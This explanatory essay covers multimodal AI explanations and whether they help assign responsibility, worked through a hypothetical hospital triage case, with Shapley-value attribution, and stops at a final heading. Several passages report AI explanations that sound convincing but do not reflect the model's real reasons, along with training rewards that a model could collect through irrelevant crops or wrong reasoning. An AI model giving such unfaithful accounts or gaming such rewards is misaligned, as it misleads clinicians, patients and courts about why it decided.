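# Multimodal explanations of AI decisions and whether they help people judge responsibility

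## What an AI explanation is and what accountability requires

A multimodal explanation accounts for an AI system's decision in more than one form, such as a medical image with certain regions marked and a written reason beside it. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, research on making the output of AI models understandable to people. Engineers have built them for systems that diagnose disease, answer questions about photographs and drive cars. Lawyers and computer scientists also hope that explanations will help settle who is at fault when a decision causes harm.

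In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage system that assesses patients with a cough from a chest X-ray, a note typed by the front-desk nurse, and a recording of the cough. The system rates one patient as low risk, and the nurse accepts the rating and sends the patient home. The patient has pneumonia, collapses the next morning, and leaves intensive care with permanent lung damage.

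Afterwards, the patient wants to know why the hospital sent them home and whether they can do anything about it. The nurse wants to know whether it was reasonable to trust the rating, and whether having clicked "accept" will come up in a lawsuit. The hospital has to decide whether to switch the system off tonight, and whether the problem lies with its staff, its procedures or the product. The system's developer wants to find and fix the error. A court will want to know what duties each party owed the patient and who failed to meet them.

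Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted the people around a machine-learning system into roles for this reason. In their terms, the nurse is both an operator, who gives the system its inputs and receives its output, and an executor, who makes decisions based on that output. The patient is a decision-subject, and courts and regulators are examiners. These roles are hard to separate in practice. In their own medical example, the team debated who the executor was, since an examiner would hold the doctor responsible for a treatment decision, yet the patient has the last word. Unlike the others, examiners arrive months later, so they need the system to have stored its explanations along with its decisions, or to be able to regenerate exactly what the nurse saw. Regenerating it may take considerable resources if the developer has since updated the model.

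The nurse's worry about the click is realistic. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs. The physicians assumed that they would be responsible for a bad outcome; as one put it, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". Their record systems already show safety warnings that a doctor must click to confirm, and record the click as an acceptance of responsibility. The physicians did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal meaning, so they expected to avoid using the tool's output.

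Lawsuits over AI in patient care have so far mostly targeted parties other than clinicians. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, reviewed 31 US lawsuits and reported harms and found no claim against a physician over a decision that involved an AI tool. Eleven of the 12 lawsuits concerned clinical decisions, and in all eleven someone other than a physician used the tool, typically a health insurer or a state government that denied or cut care. Twelve lawsuits from two databases cannot rule out future lawsuits against clinicians, but they do suggest that an explanation written for a nurse misses much of what a patient's lawyer needs. Mansi and Riedl conclude that explanations for clinicians matter but will not protect patients by themselves. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly argues that designers who start from the clinician risk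 leaving out the patient, whom the decision affects most.

According to *From Explainability to Action* (2025), hospital administrators need audit trails and documentation. Staff and patients may not want the same record. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a panel of clinicians, developers, administrators and patients that Geneva University Hospitals assembled to work out what the hospital should disclose about AI. The panel rejected a proposal to note AI involvement in the care plan.

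### Modalities in the input and in the explanation

A modality is a form of information, such as text, image or sound. The triage system takes in three modalities, but its explanation need not use the same number. The nurse might get only a sentence, or a sentence and the X-ray with a heat map over it (a colour overlay marking the regions that supposedly mattered to the decision).

In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) count an explanation as multimodal if the model takes in several modalities, the explanation uses several, or the explanation is in a different modality from the input. They sort the methods into four types.

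| The model takes in | The explanation uses | Example from Rodis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One modality | One, different from the input | A photograph of a bird; a written reason for naming the species |
| One modality | Two or more | A photograph; a heat map and a written reason |
| Two or more | One | A photograph and a written question about it; a heat map |
| Two or more | Two or more | A photograph and a written question about it; a heat map and a written reason |

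This definition is broad enough to include one sentence about one photograph, even though that combines nothing. The triage system belongs in one of the bottom two rows, and which one matters to the nurse. If the hospital shows only a heat map on the X-ray but the rating came mostly from the cough recording, the nurse is studying the wrong evidence, even if the map accurately shows what the X-ray contributed.

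According to Rodis and colleagues, the field's main challenges include finding the most influential modality and explaining how a model fuses its inputs. Rüffer, Mateja and Heinzl (2026) point out in *Explaining Multimodal AI Predictions* that someone must also decide which modalities to mention, which relations between them, and in how much detail. They found no existing framework for how the content of a multimodal explanation shapes a person's reasoning.

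### True of the model, or only convincing

The triage model is a large neural network, and its developer did not build it to be readable. Any reason the nurse sees is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it comes from an extra step that accounts for the rating, such as a heat map that software computes from the network once the rating exists. (Rodis and colleagues reserve "post-hoc" for methods that work from a model's output and leave its internal structure alone.) Tomsett and colleagues separate the explanation, which is the information a system provides, from the interpretation, which is what a person comes to understand from it. The information can be false, or a person can draw the wrong conclusion from true information.

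An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output. If the rating depended on the words "no fever" in the nurse's note, an explanation that cites those words is faithful, even if every doctor thinks they are a bad reason to send someone home. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. "The lungs appear clear on the X-ray" would convince many clinicians, even if the X-ray had barely affected the rating.

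Plausibility is much easier to produce than faithfulness. A developer can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, and it will produce similar ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses this as an example of a method that doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The paper also describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models have a similar weakness when they explain their own answers, because their training makes such explanations plausible by default.

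No one can check an explanation against a model's true reason for a decision, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

### Who has to answer, and for what

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a definition of accountability for the study of European government that lets an observer check whether it exists in a given case. The definition is narrower than the word's use in political talk, where it often means little more than good conduct. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspectorate, a parliament or a professional body. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify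 their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but some must be possible. Bovens therefore argues that transparency is not enough. A hospital that published every heat map on its website would be transparent, but publication alone would not make anyone answer to a forum for their conduct.

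By this definition, the triage system cannot be the actor, because no tribunal can oblige it to justify itself and a penalty would not matter to it. The possible actors are the nurse, the hospital and the developer, and the heat map is at most evidence that one of them could present.

Deciding whom to hold accountable is hard, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One way to avoid this problem is to hold a hospital liable as an organisation, without establishing which employee erred. A medical disciplinary tribunal instead tries to establish how far one physician's own performance met professional standards. The hospital also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums it answers to want different information and judge by different criteria, so an explanation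 that satisfies an inspector may be of little use to a court.

Causal responsibility requires less than accountability does, because it means only having contributed to the outcome. If a faulty microphone cut off half the cough, it helped to cause the harm, but nobody would blame it. Blame is a negative judgement of someone for a harm that has already happened, and it usually has preconditions. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, takes two from the philosopher Watson: the person must know what they are doing and have control over it. A duty to prevent harm applies before anything has gone wrong. US physicians, for example, have a legal duty to give treatment that meets professional standards of skill and diligence. Mansi and colleagues explain that a malpractice claim alleges a breach of this duty. A forum may have to consider causes, blame and duties. Olsen's definition of accountability,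 which appears in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes establishing the facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to the conduct and to the reasons given for it.

Zeiser distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability concerns who is to blame, answerability concerns who is in a position to explain and justify the conduct, and attributability concerns whose decision it was. Bovens's definition covers the first two together, and Zeiser notes that writers on public administration often merge them. A person can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, a manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made, and someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain the decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

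Attributability, the least familiar of these ideas, is a problem in the nurse's case. A triage rating depends on a trade-off between missing sick patients and filling beds with healthy ones, and someone other than the nurse chose the balance. If the nurse follows the rating without knowing what that balance is, the discharge reflects a value judgement that the nurse never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap and suggests letting decision-makers see the values a tool presupposes and either endorse or adjust them. A heat map doesn't help with this because it marks regions of an image and doesn't show the trade-off.

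### Two meanings of "attribution"

Computer scientists and psychologists use the word "attribution" for different things. Input attribution is a calculation of how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, and a heat map can display the result. Causal attribution is a person's judgement of what or who caused an outcome. Usage varies in the literature. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use "causal attribution" for the account of a model's own steps and "social attribution" for the intent that people read into those steps.

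This confusion could do real damage in the triage case. Suppose the heat map is brightest over the lower left lung because those pixels were calculated to have contributed most to the low-risk rating. Someone who hears that the method "attributes the decision to the X-ray" may blame the X-ray, and perhaps the radiographer who took it. But the pixels account only for the rating. The nurse then accepted that rating, after the hospital had decided to let nurses discharge patients on such ratings and the developer had chosen what to test before the sale. The heat map shows none of these decisions, nor any standard for what these people ought to have done, and without such a standard there is no basis for blame.

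People confuse the two meanings partly because they see intentions so readily. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. An explanation can accurately describe a model's steps and still lead people to see intentions in them. In one kind of text classifier, a first component selects some words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words therefore seem to be a perfect explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The model wrongly classes the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". Although the mistake looks innocent, the first component may have picked that word because "Iran" had already determined the result, in which case changing "Iran"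 to "Hawaii" would flip the classification.

The review is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real models of this kind. A separate classifier that received only the pattern of highlighting, with none of the words, predicted one model's verdicts on film reviews with about 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The highlighting therefore carried a signal that no reader would think to look for. They add that this does not prove the model relied on the signal, but that nothing guarantees it didn't.

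*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly warns that when people read intent into a model's workings, the explanation may become more convincing without becoming more faithful. A nurse who sees the lungs coloured on a map of pixel contributions may well assume that the system examined them as a radiologist would. A court could make the same assumption and treat the map as testimony from a witness who looked at the lungs and missed something.

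## Explanations that combine a marked image with a written reason

Before 2018, software that explained an AI decision about an image either highlighted parts of the image or generated a written justification. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointing and Justification model, which does both for the same decision. Given a photograph of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", the model answers "no", writes a reason that mentions the hot dog and its toppings, and highlights the hot dog.

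### How the Pointing and Justification model works

The model has two parts. An answering model chooses the answer, and an explanation model then takes that answer as one of its inputs.

The answering model runs the photograph through an image-recognition network, which divides it into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 2,048 numbers. Another network turns the question into numbers. The answering model multiplies the two sets of numbers together, so that each cell's description also reflects the question, and calculates a score for each cell. It then adds the cells up into one summary of the image, weighting each one according to its score. The model combines this summary with the question and picks one of the 3,000 most common answers in its training data.

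The explanation model starts from the finished answer. It turns the answer into numbers and multiplies them with the features that already combine image and question, so "yes" and "no" produce different features even for the same photograph and question. From these features it calculates a new score for each of the 196 cells. A function called softmax then converts the scores into an attention map, which is a set of weights, one for each cell:

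$$w_{n,m} = \frac{e^{s_{n,m}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{14}\sum_{j=1}^{14} e^{s_{i,j}}}$$

Here $s_{n,m}$ is the raw score of the cell at position $n,m$, which can be positive or negative. The exponential makes it positive and gives a cell that scores one point higher than another about 2.7 times the weight. The denominator adds up the exponentials of all 196 cells, so the resulting weights, $w_{n,m}$, sum to 1. If all the cells had the same score, each would get about 0.5 per cent of the weight. If one cell scored 5 and the rest 0, that cell would get about 43 per cent.

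The reader sees the attention map as a heat map over the photograph, but the model also uses it to write the reason. It multiplies each cell's description by its weight, adds up the results, and combines the sum with the question and the answer. A language decoder, a network that generates text one word at a time, turns the result into a sentence. For example, when asked whether the water in one photograph was calm, the model answered "no" and gave waves and foam as the reason.

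The heat map and the sentence are connected, since the decoder's information about the image came through the map. The answer did not depend on that map, because the answering model had already used its own attention map, with different weights. The reader sees only the explanation model's map. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model justifies its answers post hoc.

### People wrote the reasons for the correct answers

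Park and colleagues trained the explanation model on sentences written by people, from two datasets they collected for the purpose. They gave it no examples of where to point, so it learned to point only because doing so helped it write better sentences.

| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about a photograph | Name the activity in a photograph |
| Images | 28,180 | 18,030 |
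| Questions or activities | 32,886 question-answer pairs | 397 activities |
| Written explanations | 41,817 | 54,090 |
| Average length | 8.6 words | 14 words |

For VQA-X, the team avoided questions such as what colour a banana is, because people struggle to explain a colour. They preferred questions that earlier annotators thought a person had to be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. A model that had memorised a stock reason for each type of question would get one of the two wrong. For ACT-X, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and without naming the activity.

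In both datasets, people explained the correct answer. They could not have seen the model's answer or anything about how the model reached it, because the explanation model learned from their sentences. It therefore learned how a person would defend a true statement about a photograph. If the answering model recognises mountain biking from the colour of the trees, the explanation model will still tend to write that the rider is on a mountain path, because that is what people wrote.

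The same training also produces reasons for wrong answers. In one error that Park and colleagues show, the model wrongly classified a person's activity as vacuuming. The heat map marked an object that looked a bit like a vacuum cleaner, and the written reason supported "vacuuming". The team correctly present this as evidence that the explanation is consistent with the model's answer. However, a reader who doesn't already know the correct answer gets a plausible reason for the wrong one.

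A developer could build the triage system's explanations this way by asking radiologists to write reasons for X-rays with a known diagnosis. The reasons would be medically sound and use the right vocabulary. But for the patient with pneumonia, the system would produce a reason that explains why a healthy patient's X-ray looks healthy.

### What pointing and writing did for each other

To find out whether pointing improved the writing, Park and colleagues removed the attention map from the explanation model and compared the sentences. They used several automatic scores, including CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated sentence matches sentences that people wrote for the same item. When the explanation model received the correct answer, pointing raised the CIDEr score on VQA-X from 66.3 to 73.4. When it received the answering model's prediction, as it would in practice, the score rose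 from 63.6 to 71.3. On ACT-X, the score rose from 33.3 to 58.7 with the correct activity, but only from 16.9 to 22.0 with the predicted one. Human judges also compared 1,000 generated reasons from each dataset with reasons written by people. On VQA-X, they rated 45.1 per cent of the generated reasons as at least as good, compared with 40.1 per cent without pointing, although the team had sampled only questions that the model answered correctly.

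Training on written reasons also seems to have improved how well the model marks the relevant parts of the image. The team compared the attention maps with regions that other annotators had marked as best justifying each answer. They used rank correlation, which ranks the 196 cells by attention weight and again by the human marks, then compares the two orders. Identical orders score 1, and unrelated orders score about 0. On VQA-X, the answering model's map scored 0.22 and the explanation model's map scored 0.34. Park and colleagues credit the training on written reasons, which only the explanation model's map received. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from the explanation model receiving the answer before it computes its map, which the answering model cannot do.

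These two scores describe two maps from one system, for the same decisions, and the map that agrees better with people played no part in the answer. The gap is wider on ACT-X, where the explanation model's map scored 0.39 and the answering model's map scored 0.01. The regions that the answering model weighted bore almost no relation to the regions people considered relevant, while the displayed map looked quite reasonable. The text scores have the same limitation as the pointing scores, because they all measure agreement with people, or plausibility in the terms introduced earlier.

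Park and colleagues make a good argument that explanations should use both modalities because some reasons are easier to show and others are easier to state. When the model was asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, it wrote only that he was riding a wave. The heat map was more informative because it marked his posture. When the model was asked whether it was cloudy, it highlighted some patches of sky, which proves little, but its written reason made the answer clear by stating that the sky was clear and blue. The combination also helped people guess whether the model had answered correctly.

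### From a separate explainer to a single model

Some later systems kept the explainer separate. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) mentions e-UG, which relies on a separate prediction module. *ChartQA-X* (2025) criticizes a similar 2020 method for disconnecting answering from explaining. NLX-GPT, from 2022, instead uses one small language model trained to produce the answer and the explanation together.

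Most current systems follow the single-model approach on a much larger scale, using vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. These models write the answer and the reason as one stream of text, in which each word depends on the words before it. A reason written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced it, as in Park's model, but a reason written before the answer can.

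Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, changed only whether the prompt asked for the reason or the answer first. In one task, the model had to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. On the contradictions, a version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.2 out of 100 when it wrote its reason first and 52.1 when it answered first. The two orders led to the same verdict on only 58.1 per cent of these items. Training on written reasons raised this agreement to 93.5 per cent.

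According to Liang and colleagues, a large difference between the two orders indicates that the explanations are not causally grounded in the decision. It seems at least as natural to read the difference as a sign that they are, because a reason given first adds text for the model to work from, and if the model uses that text, its answer will sometimes change. Agreement between the orders doesn't prove much either. On one image-matching task, the older model LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7 per cent of the time but was right only 0.8 per cent of the time, apparently because it almost always chose the first image. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Liang and colleagues found that larger models handle the reason-first order more reliably.

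### Tying the words to regions of the image

A vision-language model's written reason does not come with an attention map, so developers have looked for other ways to show which part of the image a sentence refers to. This task is called visual grounding, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines as identifying the region of an image that matches a textual description. Recent models do this by writing coordinates into their reasoning, by cropping the image while reasoning, or, for video, by giving times as well as locations.

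Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained a model to follow the name of each important object with the coordinates of a box around it. In one example, the model is asked which blue object is closest to a brown chair. In its reasoning, it writes "blue mug" followed by the numbers 131, 138, 440 and 502. These are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A reader can draw the box and check whether it contains a blue mug.

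To make the training data, the team had a larger model reason about each image and kept the reasoning only if it ended in the correct answer. Another language model listed the objects that the reasoning relied on. A third system located each object with SAM3, a tool that traces the outlines of objects, and the team inserted the coordinates into the text. This produced 19,909 pieces of reasoning with 107,613 references linked to locations in the images.

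After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own reasoning and received a numerical reward, partly for correct answers and partly for the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones. The overlap score is the area that both boxes cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For example, two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score one third.

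The trained model, which started from a small version of Google's Gemma 3, improved from 56.7 to 68.1 per cent on one test of spatial relations and from 22.7 to 37.7 per cent on another. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the boxes. The team also trained a version without boxes, but it is a weak comparison because its reasoning kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning and it ended up worse than the original model. The reward for overlap by itself added at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the six tests.

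Zhang and colleagues added the boxes to reasoning that another model had already finished, so the trained model learns to mark what a sentence is about. This helps people check whether the sentence is true, but it doesn't show whether the marked region influenced the answer. The instructions can also affect which boxes are chosen. *VGR* (2025) tells one of its models to favour large regions and leave out small ones, which would be a bad rule for an X-ray with a small lesion.

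The model in *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. It writes some text and then the coordinates of a region. Software crops and enlarges that region, and the model continues with the crop as a new input. It can repeat this several times before answering. On V*, a test about small details in high-resolution photographs, accuracy rose from 71.2 per cent for the original model to 90.1 per cent.

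This looks like a tighter connection than a box in a sentence, since the model receives the evidence it cites. But the training reward doesn't depend on whether the crop is relevant. The model gets one reward for a correct answer, another for correct formatting, and a bonus if the answer is correct and it made at least one crop. It would get the full bonus for cropping a patch of empty wall if it then answered correctly.

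*Open-o3-Video* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended boxes to video, where the model must also indicate when the evidence appears. The model's reasoning names an object and gives its box and a time in seconds. During reinforcement learning, the model receives credit for a box only if the time is close enough to the correct one, because otherwise it could earn rewards by marking a prominent object at the wrong moment. Early in training, almost every predicted time would fail a strict test, so the team started with a generous tolerance and tightened it gradually.

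Meng and colleagues also checked whether the cited frames mattered by deleting them and asking the questions again. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points after they deleted the same number of random frames. The sample had only 150 questions, so these drops amount to four correct answers and one correct answer.

### Chest X-rays, and reasons written from a known answer

As in Park's datasets, reasons are still written for answers that are already known, but language models now do much of the writing. Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL write 100,000 training reasons from the correct labels.

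*VG-CoT* (2026) gives the language model GPT-4o an image, a question, the correct answer and the coordinates of the relevant evidence. The model then writes step-by-step reasoning towards that answer and must cite coordinates for every step.

The chest X-ray dataset *VinDr-CXR-VQA* comes close to the triage case. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) started with 4,394 X-rays on which experts had already labelled and boxed the abnormalities. They gave each X-ray, with its labels and boxes, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote questions, answers and a paragraph of clinical reasoning for each answer. Two radiologists reviewed 100 of the 17,597 results and accepted them all after settling seven disagreements. The reasoning may well be medically sound, but it explains diagnoses that Gemini was given.

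A medical vision-language model that the team trained on this dataset found only 9 per cent of the abnormalities that experts had boxed, although the boxes it got right overlapped well with the experts' boxes. *XBench* (2025) found that the heat maps of seven other models matched radiologists' markings reasonably well for large, well-defined abnormalities but much less well for small or diffuse ones. A nurse who sees no box over the lower left lung therefore cannot conclude that the area is free of abnormalities.

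*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that learns from examples of how radiologists reason, including their doubts and the alternatives they consider. During reinforcement learning, its reward depends on a list of abnormalities. This reward can show whether the model named the right findings, but the model could still earn it with wrong reasoning.

### What connects the reason to the decision

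In Park's design, the explanation model always receives the answer it has to justify, and image information reaches its decoder through the displayed map. This doesn't guarantee that the explanation reflects how the answering model chose the answer. If the hospital switched off an explanation model of this kind, its ratings would not change.

A reason given before the answer could affect it, but the model still has the whole image and the question, and may not need the reason. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) therefore requires both the text and the image steps to be causally relevant to the answer. DeepEyes often does not meet this requirement. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it had stated or implied an answer before receiving the first crop on 88 per cent of questions, and that it kept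 that answer in 95 per cent of those cases. They suspect that the training questions are the cause, because a model that can answer without zooming in does not need to learn from the crop. Their own model, trained on questions where the crop helps, settled on an answer early for 20 per cent of questions.

Even a correct box with a correct description can be irrelevant to the question. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. If the question is about the color of the boy's umbrella, a crop of the woman's umbrella is no evidence for the answer "red", even if the model describes the crop accurately.

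In the triage case, a box around the lungs and the sentence "no large opacity visible" could both be accurate even if the rating came mostly from the cough recording. The box can mark only the image, and the sentence would mention the recording only if the model had learned to write about it.

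## How to measure what text, image and sound each contributed

The simplest way to find out whether a rating came from the X-ray, the nurse's note or the cough recording is to remove one of them, run the model again and record how much the output changes. An auditor can use this method, called input attribution by removal, without seeing inside the model, as long as the developer lets the auditor run the model on altered inputs.

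Suppose the triage system calculates a "send home" score between 0 and 1, and the hospital sends patients home at 0.50 or more. For the patient with pneumonia, the scores are:

| Inputs the model receives | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Patient stays |
| X-ray | 0.30 | Patient stays |
| Note | 0.40 | Patient stays |
| X-ray and note | 0.80 | Patient goes home |

Adding the cough recording to any of these rows leaves the score unchanged.

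Removing only the X-ray lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, and removing only the note lowers it to 0.30. Either removal reverses the decision. The two falls, 0.40 and 0.50, can't be read as what each input contributed, because they add up to 0.90 and the inputs together raised the score by only 0.60. Adding each input on its own gives too low a total, since the X-ray alone adds 0.10 and the note alone adds 0.20, which together make up only half of the rise. The totals differ because the effect of an input depends on which other inputs the model already has.

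### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a reward fairly among players who cooperate. For an AI model, the inputs take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the reward. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when each one arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all these orders:

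$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model receives only the inputs in $S$. The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out input $j$. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when $j$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

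The triage system's three inputs can be added in six orders. The X-ray adds 0.10 in the three orders where it comes before the note and 0.40 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is 0.25. The note adds 0.20 when it comes before the X-ray and 0.50 when it comes after, so its value is 0.35. The cough recording adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

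*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) lists four properties that make these values useful. The values add up to the whole change in the score, here 0.60. Two inputs that contribute equally get equal values, and an input that never changes the score gets zero. An analyst can also add or average the values across cases, for example to compare hospitals.

### The part of the score that needs both inputs

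A cross-modal interaction is the part of an output that arises only when two modalities are present together. For the X-ray and the note, it is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither:

$$0.80 - 0.30 - 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

The last term adds back the starting 0.20, which the subtraction removes twice because each single-input score includes it. The separate effects of the X-ray and the note would together raise the score from 0.20 to 0.50, just reaching the threshold. The remaining 0.30, half of the total rise, appears only when the model has both inputs. The model may have learned, for instance, that clear-looking lungs are reassuring only if the note mentions no fever.

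The Shapley values don't show this, because they split the interaction equally. The X-ray's 0.25 is its own 0.10 plus half of the 0.30 interaction, and the note's 0.35 is its own 0.20 plus the other half. A second model that starts at 0.20 and always adds 0.25 for this X-ray and 0.35 for this note would have the same Shapley values and final score. But without the X-ray, the second model would still score 0.55 and send the patient home, whereas the first would not. Finding out whether the X-ray made the difference therefore requires the scores from the separate runs as well as the Shapley values.

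An interaction can also be negative. If the nurse had copied "lungs clear" from the radiologist's report into the note, the two inputs would partly repeat each other, and the score with both could be lower than we would expect from their separate effects.

### The case against explaining each modality separately

Developers often explain a multimodal model with tools made for one modality, such as a heat map for the image and highlighted words for the text. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that they should stop, because such explanations systematically misrepresent what drives the decision.

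His main example is close to the triage case. A model is given a chest X-ray and a clinical report and diagnoses pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. The diagnosis depends on the words "common cold" in the report, and the X-ray plays no part. But one tool produces a heat map over the lungs and another highlights phrases in the text, which together suggest that the model used both. Each tool finds the most important features within its own modality, so neither can show that the whole modality was irrelevant.

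This is a convincing objection to separate heat maps and highlights, but the example contains no interaction. A Shapley value for the X-ray as a whole would be zero, which would expose the problem. Agarwal's other example illustrates an interaction better. A model judges the sentiment of a spoken remark from the recording and the transcript. The words are positive, but the speaker's sarcastic tone leads the model to classify the remark as negative. Highlighting the positive words would be misleading because their effect depends on the tone.

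Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. The first compares the explanation with what happens when someone removes a modality $m$:

$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

$\Delta f_m$ is how much the model's output changes when a neutral stand-in replaces the modality, and $\Delta E_m$ is how much the explanation for that modality changes. The constants $\alpha_m$, which is positive, and $\beta_m$, which is zero or more, set how closely the two must match. If removing the X-ray changes the output a lot, the explanation must change a lot too. Agarwal also wants the requirement to catch explanations that credit an X-ray the model didn't use. The inequality can't do this without an upper limit on $\Delta E_m$, because when removing the X-ray doesn't change the output, the right-hand side is zero or negative and every explanation passes.

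Second, the highlighted parts of each modality must be enough to preserve the output, and removing them must change it. Third, the explanation should be stable, so a trivial change to one input should not rearrange it. In Agarwal's demonstration, slightly altering a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption unchanged, but the concept "memes" now scored higher than "puppy" in the explanation.

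Researchers have been slow to adopt such methods. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between 2020 and early 2024 and found that most explanations used attention weights, which often miss interactions between modalities.

The harm from explaining each modality separately depends on the model. If a model only adds up the contributions of each modality, as the second triage model does, an explanation of the X-ray holds whatever the note contains. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) make this point in defence of separate explanations in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. Measuring how much the modalities interact in a given model could therefore settle part of the disagreement.

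### How much each modality counts

Before Shapley-based methods, researchers usually removed or swapped a modality and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this fails when the model is already wrong, since accuracy cannot fall further even if the model relied heavily on the image. It also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a photograph. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a photograph of a dog will also reject it beside a blank image, so the image appears not to matter. Two earlier studies based on accuracy had reached opposite conclusions about whether such models rely more on text or on images.

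Parcalabescu and Frank instead calculate a Shapley value for every word fragment and every image patch, typically 16 patches per image. To remove a word they replace it with a placeholder, and to remove a patch they set its pixels to zero. They then ignore the plus and minus signs, add up the values in each modality, and report each modality's share of the total. The text share, for example, is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

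where $\Phi_T$ and $\Phi_I$ are the totals for text and image. On a set of tests in which one phrase of a caption might be wrong, CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, had an average text share of 50.7 per cent. LXMERT leaned towards the image, with a text share of 41.9 per cent, and four versions of a third model, ALBEF, leaned towards text, with 56 to 62 per cent. The differences between the ALBEF versions came from extra training on different tasks, so a developer who updates a model may also change which evidence it relies on.

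If each modality counts as one part, the triage decision is 42 per cent X-ray, 58 per cent note and 0 per cent sound. The nurse would learn from these shares not to look for the reason in the cough, but they would not distinguish the triage model from the second, purely additive model. Shares can also mislead if they ignore whether an effect is positive or negative. If one sentence in a note raised the score by 0.30 and another lowered it by 0.30, the note would receive a large share even though its overall effect was zero.

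Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied the method to two language models that accept sound. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about pieces of music and silenced short segments of each recording. The more accurate model, Qwen-Audio, answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly with an audio share of only 0.23. The other, MU-LLaMA, relied about equally on sound and text and answered 30 per cent correctly. The test itself may partly explain Qwen-Audio's low audio share, because text-only language models do as well on it as models that receive the audio. When Qwen-Audio was asked to describe the music instead, its audio share rose to 0.73.

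Sound can be useful even when its share is small. In one example, Qwen-Audio was asked which sound effect occurs in a piece, and the correct answer was a bell. For the word "bell" in its answer, the part of the recording where the bell rings received positive values. A piano note elsewhere also received a high value, although it was irrelevant to the answer.

### How much models combine their inputs

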